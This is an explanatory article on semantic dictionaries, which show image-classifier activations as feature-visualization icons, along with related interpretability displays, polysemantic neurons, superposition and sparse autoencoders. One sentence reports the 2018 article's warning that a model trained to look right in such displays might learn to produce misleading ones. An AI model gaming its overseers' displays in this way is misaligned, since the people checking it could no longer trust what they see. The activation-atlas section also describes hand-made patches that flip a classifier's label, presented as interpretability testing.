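# Semantic Dictionaries: Showing a Neural Network's Activations as Pictures of What Its Neurons Detect

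## How an activation vector becomes a row of pictures

A semantic dictionary uses pictures to show what an image-processing neural network computes at one spot in an image. It takes the largest numbers computed there and shows each as a small picture of the visual pattern that one part of the network responds to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method in the online journal Distill. The method belongs to interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

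An image classifier starts from red, green and blue values for every pixel and ends with a probability for each label it can assign. People can read both ends. The hidden layers in between each turn the previous layer's numbers into new numbers, which have no labels. In a blog post announcing the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that the usual answer to which neurons are active is "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even experts much. The index 538 is an accident of training. The size of an activation also means little by itself, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a follow-up to the 2018 article, describes these values as "unitless". Olah and Satyanarayan wanted to be able to report that the floppy ear detector fired.

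### The block of numbers

The 2018 article uses GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and GoogLeNet sorts pictures into 1,000 of its classes. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and passes it through a stack of layers with names such as mixed3b and mixed4d.

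The output of mixed4d is a 14 by 14 by 528 block of numbers. The first two axes give a position in the image, and the third gives the channel, a single detector that the network applies in the same way at every position. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly that detector responds at that position. Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position, so mixed4d has 103,488 neurons, though researchers often call the channel itself a neuron. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the input image, but each activation depends on a wider area than a 16-pixel square.

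The activation vector at a position consists of the values of all 528 channels there. GoogLeNet replaces every negative value with zero, so each entry is zero or positive. A semantic dictionary is a way to read one such vector.

### Making the icons

The pictures come from feature visualization, a technique whose core idea Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed the version that the semantic dictionary uses. Feature visualization changes an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, unlike training, which changes the weights so that the network handles a set of images better.

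The program starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network, and reads the chosen channel's activations at every position. Every operation in the network is close enough to differentiable that the program can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the channel's response and the rate at which the response would rise. The program slightly adjusts all the pixels in those directions, runs the new image through the network, and repeats. It can also optimize the image for a single neuron, which gives a clearer picture in some layers, but the icons in the semantic dictionary are optimized for whole channels.

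The procedure does not work in this bare form. The image fills with high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the channel but don't look like anything recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspected that these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. They traced part of the problem to the operations that shrink the network's grid from layer to layer, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they did not claim to understand it fully.

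The remedy has two parts. First, before each step, the program randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees, then applies a second, smaller shift. A pattern that excites the channel only when every pixel is in exactly the right place no longer has an advantage, while an ear or an eye still excites the channel. Second, the program adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier components) instead of adjusting pixels directly. It scales these waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy and removes the correlation between colours, so the same objective pushes the image less towards fine noise. The published pictures took 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimization algorithm.

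Other ways of suppressing the noise also have drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step removes real edges along with the noise. Steering the result with a second model that has learned what photographs look like produces the most lifelike pictures, but it is then hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

A simpler method would be to skip optimization and show dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate the channel strongly. Olah and colleagues preferred generated images because a photograph shows both what activated the channel and whatever usually appears with it. If a channel detects snouts and most snouts in the training set appear above grass, the photographs will show grass as well. An image generated by following the gradient contains mostly what raised the activation. They noted that other kinds of visualization would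 work equally well in a semantic dictionary.

The pictures vary considerably with the layer's depth. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b. The earliest of these layers produce textures. In mixed4d, some channels recognizably detect dog snouts, primates, snake heads or restaurant dishes, while others respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes most of the pictures from mixed5b as "nonsensical collages". A semantic dictionary can be no more legible than its icons, so mixed4d is a favourable layer for building one.

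### From vector to display

Along with the article, Olah and Satyanarayan announced Lucid, a software library for feature visualization, and a set of notebooks, documents containing code that a reader can run in a browser. One notebook builds a semantic dictionary for GoogLeNet. The algorithm is short:

1. In advance, generate one icon for each channel in the layer and store them all in a single large grid. This takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so the notebook comes with finished grids for mixed3a to mixed5a.
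2. Run the image through the network and keep the layer's block of activations.
3. Take the activation vector at the chosen position.
4. Sort its entries from largest to smallest and keep the top four, with their channel numbers.
5. Look up the icon for each of the four channels and draw it above a grey bar whose height is proportional to the activation. An activation of 1,000 gives a bar as tall as the icon.

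Moving the pointer across the image changes the position and the row of icons. The display opens at the position with the largest single activation in the layer, so the reader first sees a place where at least one detector responds very strongly.

All the optimization happens in step 1. After that, the program only looks up icons, as in a dictionary. Each channel has one icon, which is the same for every image and every position. If a channel's icon shows a floppy ear, the same ear appears whether the detector has responded to a labrador or misfired on a leather glove. The row conveys information about the current image only through which icons appear, their order, and the heights of their bars, so it is not a rendering of what the photograph contains.

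The definition in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs every activation with a visualization and sorts the pairs by magnitude. It doesn't limit how many pairs to show. The limit of four comes from the notebook.

### How much four icons cover

The cut can leave out many active channels. Suppose that at one position of mixed4d, four channels have activations of 900, 600, 500 and 400, another hundred have activations of 100 each, and the remaining 424 are at zero. The display shows icons for the first four, with bars at 90%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the icon's height, and omits the other hundred active channels.

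| | Four channels shown | Hundred channels omitted | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 2,400 | 10,000 | 19% |
| Sum of squared activations | 1,580,000 | 1,000,000 | 61% |

The second row uses the vector's squared length, the natural measure if the aim is to approximate the vector with as few entries as possible. The four icons do fairly well by that measure, but they leave out four fifths of the plain sum.

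Which figure matters more depends on how the next layer weights the activations. Each detector there computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, using weights that the display doesn't show. If its weights on the hundred weak channels are a mix of positive and negative, their contributions mostly cancel and the four strong channels tend to have the larger effect. If all its weights have the same sign and similar size, the weak channels together contribute about four times as much as the strong ones.

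The numbers are made up, but a vector with many zeros is realistic. *SCNN* (2017), a paper on a chip design that exploits such zeros, measured several networks, including GoogLeNet, and found layers in which as few as 30% of activations were non-zero. In *Distill-Net*, Motamedi, Fong and colleagues (2018) tested how many activations in GoogLeNet they could set to zero without changing the classification. For one sample input, the share rose from 57% in an early layer to 98% in the last mixed layer. This gives some support to a display that drops weak activations, since many of them evidently made no difference to the label. But the result comes from a single image, and a weak activation can change the network's confidence or a runner-up class's score without changing which label comes first.

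Because GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero, a channel that just missed its threshold and one that was nowhere near it both end up at zero. A tall bar does not mean that the channel mattered to the final answer. Attribution, a separate technique that the 2018 article combines with the icons, estimates how much a channel mattered.

The notebook ranks channels by raw activation, although their scales may differ, so channels whose values are generally high will repeatedly appear in the top four. Suppose one channel averages 450 over ordinary photographs and reaches 500 here, while another averages 5 and reaches 350. The first ranks higher, although the second's activation is far more informative about this particular image. Dividing each activation by the channel's average would reverse the order. One reason to keep the raw values is that the next layer receives them, so 500 enters its sums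 as 500, however ordinary that value is for the channel. But a reader can easily mistake a ranking of what is large here for a ranking of what is unusual here. Scale also matters when making the pictures. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that evening out the spread of activations in different directions can improve feature visualizations, for reasons that were not fully understood.

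### Origins, and the choice of GoogLeNet

According to the contributions listed in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Alexander Mordvintsev built the first demonstrations in 2015, before the idea had its name. They combined feature visualizations with activations and with methods for compressing many dimensions into a few. DeepDream, the Google program known for its hallucinatory pictures, came out of the same research that year. Chris Olah generalized the work in early 2017 and added attribution. Ian Johnson and Olah coined the term "semantic dictionaries", and Arvind Satyanarayan made most of the final interactive diagrams. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists the Lucid software as archived and last updated in February 2023.

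The authors said they used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. They supplied code for trying the method on other networks but demonstrated it only on GoogLeNet, where they expected it to look best.

Later evidence only partly supports them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict what activates individual units in nine vision models, and found none of the newer models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. But when participants worked from real photographs, most differences between the models were not statistically significant. GoogLeNet stood out more when they worked from feature visualizations, but researchers had developed the settings for these mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues retuned the most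 important settings for each model but could not retune them all, so it remains unclear how much of GoogLeNet's apparent clarity comes from its neurons and how much from the visualization settings.

A semantic dictionary can also use combinations of channels. Any weighted combination defines a direction in the 528-dimensional space of activation vectors, and feature visualization can make an icon for that direction. If h is the activation vector and v is the list of weights, the program optimizes an image to increase h · v, the sum of each activation times its weight. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single channel. To build a dictionary from a new set of directions, the program writes the activation vector as a weighted sum of those directions, sorts the coefficients by size, and draws the matching icons. The coefficients can now be negative, however, and an icon made by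 maximizing a direction is a poor guide to what the opposite direction represents.

Olah and colleagues left open which directions to use as dictionary entries. They expected combinations of channels, such as the "neuron groups" they computed separately for each image, to make better entries in networks whose meaningful features line up less well with single channels.

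## How the 2018 article builds its displays on semantic dictionaries

A semantic dictionary covers one position at a time. To take in a whole photograph at mixed4d, a reader would have to move the pointer across 196 positions and remember each row of icons. The dictionary also doesn't show how the network used the activations afterward. The other displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* fill these gaps, but each loses other information.

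### One picture per position

The activation grid replaces the row of icons with a single picture for each position. The program treats the whole activation vector at that position as a direction and optimizes an image to raise all the channels' responses, weighting each channel by its activation in the photograph. For mixed4d this gives 196 small pictures in a 14 by 14 grid. Unlike the icons, these pictures can't be prepared in advance, because every new photograph produces new vectors.

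The weak channels that a four-icon display omits have some influence on the picture. But the picture blends all the channels, so a reader who sees fur in a cell cannot tell whether one detector or twenty produced it.

The article's notebook for this display, *Activation Grids*, contains two versions of the code. The first optimizes every cell independently, and the result looks incoherent because many different images fit the same vector. One cell may show a dog's snout facing left while its neighbour shows one facing right. The second version finds six sets of channels that tend to be active together. It builds each picture partly from an image unique to that cell and partly from images shared by cells with similar activations. Any cell can still produce any picture, but similar vectors now tend to produce similar pictures. Some of the grid's smoothness therefore comes from the drawing method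 rather than the network.

The pictures also don't show how strong the activations were. Doubling every number in a vector leaves its direction unchanged, so a blank wall with faint activations can get as vivid a picture as the dog's face. The article shows this strength by scaling the area of each cell with the magnitude of its activation vector. Side-by-side grids for several layers show that the network detects edges in the early layers and object parts in the later ones.

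### From activation to effect

None of this explains why the network chose a label. For that the article uses attribution, which estimates how much a neuron contributed to an output. If a neuron has activation h and a class has score y, then

attribution = h × ∂y/∂h

The score here is the logit, the number the network computes for a class before it converts all 1,000 scores into probabilities. The second factor is the gradient, which is how fast the score rises with the neuron's activation.

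A semantic dictionary cannot explain a decision by itself, because it lists neurons by activation and the most active neuron may not affect the label's score most. Suppose a fur detector has activation 10 and a floppy-ear detector has activation 5. If the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" score is 0.02 for fur and 0.2 for ears, fur contributes 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and ears contribute 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The semantic dictionary puts fur first, although ears contribute five times as much to the score. A third detector with activation 20 and gradient −0.1 would come before both, even though it lowers the score by 2.

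Activation and contribution differ in practice too. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured both in ResNet-50, a later image classifier, over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations. The paper also points out that a highly active unit can inhibit the output. Most of this work used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps, because activation times gradient fluctuates when computed at a single point.

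### How far the estimate holds

The formula treats the score as a linear function of the neuron's activation. This is accurate for mixed5b, the last mixed layer, because after it GoogLeNet only averages the activations over positions and takes a weighted sum. It is an approximation for mixed4d, because several layers between mixed4d and the score set negative values to zero.

Olah and colleagues defended attribution between adjacent layers by saying that the mapping between them is "essentially linear". That description is less accurate for GoogLeNet's named layers. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues published, two of the four parallel routes through a mixed layer compute weighted sums twice, setting negative values to zero each time, so even the step from mixed4d to mixed4e is not a single linear operation.

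"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" expresses doubts about attribution over longer distances. It says there is reason to think all existing attribution methods "aren't quite right", and it discusses one problem, path dependence. Suppose a score equals the ear response multiplied by the snout response, and both responses go from 0 to 1. If the ear response rises first, the score stays at 0 until the snout response rises, so the snout seems to deserve all the credit. If the snout response rises first, the ear seems to deserve it all. Activation times gradient assigns 1 to each, a total of 2, although the score is only 1.

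The authors suggested that a display could show how path-dependent an attribution is. They did not believe path dependence dominated their own results, because in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. They gave no measurements to support this.

A later experiment gives the formula some support. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), researchers used activation times gradient to rank channels by their contribution to the predicted class's margin. They took 16 correctly classified bird photographs per model and replaced the activations of the top 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels with average values. In all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, the margin fell further than when they replaced randomly chosen channels. The formula evidently finds channels that matter to the decision,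 but beating random channels does not show that it gives the right sizes for their contributions.

### Attribution by position

Each position at mixed4d has 528 attributions to a given class, one per channel. Their sum is the position's total contribution to that class, which equals the dot product of its activation vector with the gradient.

Researchers usually show attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the label. Olah and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and that a saliency map covers only one class at a time. They instead attributed the label to positions in the hidden layers, so they could ask whether, for example, a floppy ear detected at a particular position mattered.

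The program computes each position's attribution to all 1,000 classes, compresses the 1,000 numbers into a few, and shows them as colours over the activation grid. Pointing at a cell brings up the classes it contributes to most. Pointing also highlights related positions in the other hidden layers, since the same formula works for an activation in a later layer as for a class score.

Without correction, these maps look speckled. At several points GoogLeNet shrinks its grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to that value's position. The article spreads the gradient over each window in proportion to the activations and cancels the remaining checkerboard pattern. This makes the maps readable, but they no longer show the network's exact gradient.

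The display cannot show which detector was responsible for a cell's effect. The effect of a cell on the dog's head may come from the ear, fur or snout detector, and the total is the same in each case.

### Attribution by channel

Adding up one channel's attributions over all 196 positions gives the channel's total attribution. The semantic dictionary labels each channel with an icon, so the reader sees, for example, a floppy ear with the total beside it. Pointing at an icon lays a heatmap of the channel's activations over the photograph and lists the classes the channel supports most. Clicking on the icon shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to the channel and the higher-layer channels it supports most.

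*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with a display that compares two possible labels for one image. In Google's announcement of the article, the image is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, and the labels are "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The program calculates how much each mixed4d channel contributes to each label's score and shows icons for the channels that matter to the choice, with their net evidence for each label. A reader can point at an icon to see whether the channel responded to the puppy, the kitten or the background.

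Summing a channel's contributions over positions can hide effects that cancel out. If a channel adds 2 to a score at one position and subtracts 2 at another, its total is zero and it doesn't appear in the display. Melander and colleagues found that the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions were highly correlated in the early layers of ResNet-50, and that this correlation weakened with depth. If GoogLeNet behaves similarly, a channel's total is least informative in the early layers.

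The other difficulty is that there is too much to examine. Olah and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to go through the long tail of channels that slightly affect an output. Splitting the channels by position would restore the lost detail but leave the reader with 103,488 neurons to go through.

### Neuron groups

Many channels and positions are active together, so the article looks for a few combinations that account for most of the activity. It first flattens the block of activations into a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. For mixed4d, A is 196 by 528. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

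A ≈ S × C

With six groups, S is 196 by 6 and C is 6 by 528. The algorithm adjusts both to make the squared error small while keeping every entry at zero or above. Each row of C is a direction, and the program makes an icon from it. The matching column of S shows how strongly that direction occurs at each position. Together the two matrices hold 4,344 numbers in place of 103,488.

Because no entry can be negative, one group cannot cancel out part of another. This makes the approximation less efficient than it could be, but the article reports that the groups seemed "more independent and semantically meaningful" than those from an unconstrained method. The constraint also suits GoogLeNet's activations, which are never negative.

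A group also has an attribution: multiply its share of each activation by the gradient there and add up the results. For the puppy and kitten, the authors' example code gives these values, with the groups ordered from left to right by where in the photograph they peak:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
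| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 favour the Labrador over the cat by a combined 8.3, and groups 5 and 6 favour the cat by a combined 4.6. Group 4 raises both scores almost equally, so it hardly affects the choice between the two animals. Six groups, each with its own map, are much easier to take in than 528 channels.

The program computes the groups afresh for each image, and the authors warned that reusing them on another image would not work well. Neuron groups therefore lack the fixed entries of a semantic dictionary, so an icon for group 3 in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Other researchers used the same factorization to get entries that apply across images. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) factorizes the activations of several images together, which gives each group a heatmap in every image. *CRAFT* (2022)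 factorizes activations from many image crops, stores the resulting directions, and then uses them to describe any new image.

The groups also depend on what is factorized. Olah and colleagues factorized activations, which favours groups that describe what the network detected. They noted that factorizing gradients would favour what could change the output, and factorizing attributions would favour what caused it. Melander and colleagues later took an approach similar to factorizing attributions, breaking contributions into patterns that recur across many images. In intermediate layers, these patterns matched ImageNet classes more closely than patterns found in the activations did. Disabling recognition of a chosen class also required removing fewer channels when the channels were chosen using these patterns.

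### A scheme for describing displays

The article describes every element of these displays by its content, such as activations or attributions, and its style of presentation, such as feature visualization or an ordinary chart. It also identifies which layer of the network the element shows and how that layer is divided into units.

| Display | Content | Style | Units of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
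| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Icons with bars | Neurons |
| Activation grid | Activations | One generated picture per cell | Positions |
| Spatial attribution | Attributions | Coloured map over the grid | Positions |
| Channel attribution | Attributions | Icons with values | Channels |
| Neuron groups | Activations and attributions | Icons with maps | Combinations of channels and positions |

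The scheme makes it easier to see which combinations nobody has tried. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposes adding training images as another kind of unit, to show which of them most caused a floppy-ear detector to fire. It also suggests that people could use such displays to give feedback during training, so that a model makes the right decisions for the right reasons. It warns that a model optimized to look right in a display might learn to produce misleading displays.

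### Activation atlases

All the displays so far start from one image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extends the activation grid to a million ImageNet training images. It runs each image through GoogLeNet and keeps the activation vector from one random position. An algorithm then arranges the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The paper divides the plane into cells, averages the vectors in each cell, and generates one picture per average.

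For these pictures they changed the objective. If h is the activation vector that the generated image produces and v is the target, the program maximizes

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

An image's score is the usual dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An image that excites the channels strongly but in the wrong proportions therefore scores lower than it would with the dot product alone. Each cell also carries the label that its vectors support most, determined by averaging the vectors' attributions.

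The atlas led to predictions that the researchers could test. In a comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic picture appeared on the diver's side, although its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use the same features for locomotives and air tanks. Another picture combined a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball, and pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". The researchers then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images. The patches produced the intended label in about 2 in 5 images, or 1 in 2 with the best size and corner. The researchers also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't just covering up evidence for the original label. Patches made by optimization work far more reliably, but people worked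 out what to use for these patches just by looking at the pictures.

An atlas shows only the kinds of activation that occur in its sample, and a different layout algorithm or cell size can change how it looks. Averaging also hides how individual channels combine, which the semantic dictionary at least partly shows.

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues made atlases for UNI, a network for analysing microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists independently labelled the generated pictures, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue. For broad cancer groups, it was 0.82 in a set of five cancers and 0.37 in a set of eleven. With the finest labels in the larger set,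 it fell to 0.11. The pathologists also agreed less about real slides when the labels were finer, so the pictures are not the only reason for the drop. Gustav and colleagues advise reading the atlases as exploratory summaries of what the network has learned, not as causal explanations of its decisions.

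## Whether a neuron has one meaning

Using one fixed icon per channel makes sense only if the channel responds to much the same thing in every image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that its displays depend on neurons having "a relatively consistent meaning across different input images".

There is strong evidence that some neurons have one meaning. The best studied are the curve detectors of mixed3b, a family of channels that each respond to curves at one orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested them in seven ways in *Zoom In*. Images generated to activate the detectors contained curves, as did photographs that strongly activated them. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond. They also wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, and these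 detectors behaved much like the originals. The researchers could not rule out a rare second trigger, but a picture of a curve is a fair dictionary entry for such a channel.

### A channel for cats and cars

Other channels clearly break the assumption, as the authors knew. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed that channel 55 of mixed4e responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Zoom In* lists its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate the channel contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it doesn't seem to detect some subtle pattern that cats and cars share. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

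Suppose the icon for channel 55 shows the front of a car and the photograph shows a cat. The cat's face activates the channel, so a car appears in the row above a tall bar. The activation is correct, but the icon doesn't show what caused it, and a reader could easily conclude that the network had partly mistaken the cat for a car. Displays built on the icons have the same problem. For example, if the channel raises the score for "tiger cat", channel attribution shows a car as evidence for a cat.

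The 2018 article argues that a detector can be useful without being flawless, and that seeing when one misfires can be interesting. That is a reasonable answer for a floppy-ear detector that responds to a leather glove. But channel 55 isn't misfiring when it responds to a cat, and the reader can't tell from the display whether a response is a misfire.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes such channels as more common in deeper layers, though it gives no count. They begin to appear in mixed4d. In mixed4e, many channels respond to several things, though these often look alike. One responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, and a single picture of a broad, shallow disc might represent both. In mixed5b, the pictures are mostly nonsensical collages, and the neurons no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas.

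### Several icons for one channel

The 2018 article suggests two remedies, and the simpler is to give each channel several icons. *Feature Visualization* had a way to make them: optimize several images together and penalize them for resembling one another. To compare the images, the program computes a table G for each one. The entry for channels i and j adds up the product of their activations over all positions, so it is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The program then treats each table as one long vector and adds this term to the quantity it maximizes:

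C = −Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs of images a and b

The term is highest when the images excite different combinations of channels.

Diverse images can correct a mistaken reading. The ordinary visualization of channel 143 in mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, which suggests that the channel mostly detects fur texture. Photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For channel 55, the method produces images of cats, foxes and cars. But pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, and may not separate them the way a person would, for example into footballs and golf balls.

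Even with perfect icons, a semantic dictionary can't show which meaning applies when a neuron has several. Three icons can show that channel 55 may mean cat, fox or car, but the channel still has only one activation and one bar. The reader has to look at the photograph to find out which meaning applies, even though the row was meant to show what the network had detected there.

### Choosing other directions

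The article's other remedy is to rotate the dictionary so that each entry is a combination of channels with a cleaner meaning. This can undo some kinds of mixing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two things, cats as (0.8, 0.6) and cars as (0.6, 0.8). Each neuron responds to both. If the dictionary instead uses these two vectors as its entries, a cat activates only the cat entry and a car only the car entry. This isn't strictly a rotation, which would keep the entries at right angles, but the idea is the same.

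In 2017 it was unclear which directions to choose. *Feature Visualization* mentions a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that random directions seemed as meaningful as single neurons, and a later finding by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. In the experience it reports, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why neurons might have an advantage. The network sets negative values to zero one channel at a time, which makes the channel axes different from all other directions and favors features that line up with them.

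That incentive competes with an incentive to represent more features than the layer has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent the extra features. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were constantly active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so when each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

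*Zoom In* describes what appears to be the same thing in GoogLeNet. A channel in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. The 2018 article uses mixed4d to compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat", and a semantic dictionary there could show dog icons for a photograph of a car. The network can still recover the dog feature later, as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

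### Three features in two neurons

A small invented example shows why rotation is not enough. Let one neuron respond to cats and another to dogs, and let the network represent cars by activating both:

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), car = (0.71, 0.71)

A dictionary of neurons describes a car as 0.71 of a cat plus 0.71 of a dog. A dictionary with entries for cat, dog and car could describe it as one car, but then some vectors would have more than one description. For example, the vector (1, 1) could be one cat plus one dog, or 1.41 of a car, since 1.41 × 0.71 is about 1.

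One way to decide is to use a sparsity penalty, which favours the description whose coefficients have the smallest sum. The car's coefficient is 1.41 and the cat and dog coefficients sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty selects the car. That is usually right if cats and dogs rarely appear together, but it is wrong when both are present, as in the 2018 article's photograph of a puppy and a kitten.

Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two axes give only two entries at any angle, and there are three things to name. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that no rotation can recover all the features when there are more features than dimensions. The dictionary therefore needs more entries than the layer has channels.

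The post also warns against treating every polysemantic neuron as a sign of superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with another cause. A network has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and must give a different answer to each of four equally likely inputs. If the neuron turns on for only one input, the network answers that one correctly and guesses among three answers for the rest. Its average loss, the error measure that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two inputs, the network always guesses between two answers, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. A larger dictionary could not separate the two meanings, because the activation is identical for both inputs.

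A polysemantic neuron's icon may also be less misleading when the neuron is very active. In some of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many neurons had one main feature, which caused nearly all their strongest activations, and other features that caused weaker ones. If GoogLeNet's channels are similar, readers can trust tall bars more than short ones, because the program optimizes each icon for a strong response and the icon therefore usually shows the main feature. Channel 55 may be an exception, since images optimized to excite it strongly include both cats and cars.

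### Learning a larger dictionary

Bricken and colleagues looked for the missing entries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activation vectors. They used it on a small language model, but the method is the same for images. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant vector. To get the strengths, the SAE subtracts b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each entry, and sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the approximation, plus a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes most strengths zero for any one vector. The directions are the same for every image, unlike the neuron groups in the 2018 article.

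A semantic dictionary based on neurons is a special case of this formula in which b is zero, each dᵢ is the axis of one channel, and fᵢ(x) is that channel's activation. The sum reproduces x exactly, but the entries are as ambiguous as the channels. An SAE's entries may be less ambiguous, though its sum only approximates x.

In a semantic dictionary, "dictionary" means a table in which a reader looks up a picture for each channel, while in dictionary learning, the branch of mathematics that SAEs belong to, it means the set of vectors dᵢ, whether or not anyone has given them pictures. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers first used sparse dictionary learning to model biological neurons as the sparse factors underlying natural images. Bricken and colleagues trace their method to dictionary learning and related research, not to the 2018 article, although Chris Olah worked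 on both the method and the article. Elhage and colleagues connect the two ideas, writing that solving superposition would make it possible to build something like a semantic dictionary for every model.

Overlapping directions make the icons harder to draw. In the two-neuron example, an image optimized for its dot product with the car direction could contain a cat and a dog, because together they score as high as a car of strength 1.41. Optimizing the SAE's strength fᵢ instead may help a little, because its learned constant can act as a threshold, so that a cat alone, which scores 0.71, counts as zero.

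### Returning to GoogLeNet

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of GoogLeNet, up to mixed3b. The data came from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often, because most positions show background and activate little. Each SAE trained on 5 billion activation vectors in total. For mixed3b, each SAE had eight times as many directions as there were channels in the part of the layer it covered.

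*Zoom In* described the curve detectors as covering every orientation. Gorton tested them with synthetic curves and found some orientations to which no neuron responded. Some of the SAE's directions matched known curve detectors, and others detected curves at the missing orientations. A dictionary of neurons has no suitable entry for those curves, so better icons for the existing channels would not help.

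Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into three directions: one for each curve and another that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve direction was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve direction's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve directions rose. This fits the suspicion, since a stronger penalty adds more to the training loss when two dictionary entries describe one curve. The dictionary's contents therefore depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

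Gorton called the paper a very early report and did not try to show systematically that its examples were typical. The SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one of each layer's parallel branches, because Gorton assumed that a feature would mostly stay within one branch. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 times as many directions as channels (8,448 for mixed4d). These SAEs keep the 32 largest strengths and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Some directions in mixed4b responded to animals facing left or facing right, and directions in mixed4d seemed to respond to particular species. But a cleaner direction evidently doesn't guarantee a clearer icon, because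 the generated pictures were often so abstract that Bozoukov needed dataset examples to interpret them. The pictures agreed with those examples "more often than not".

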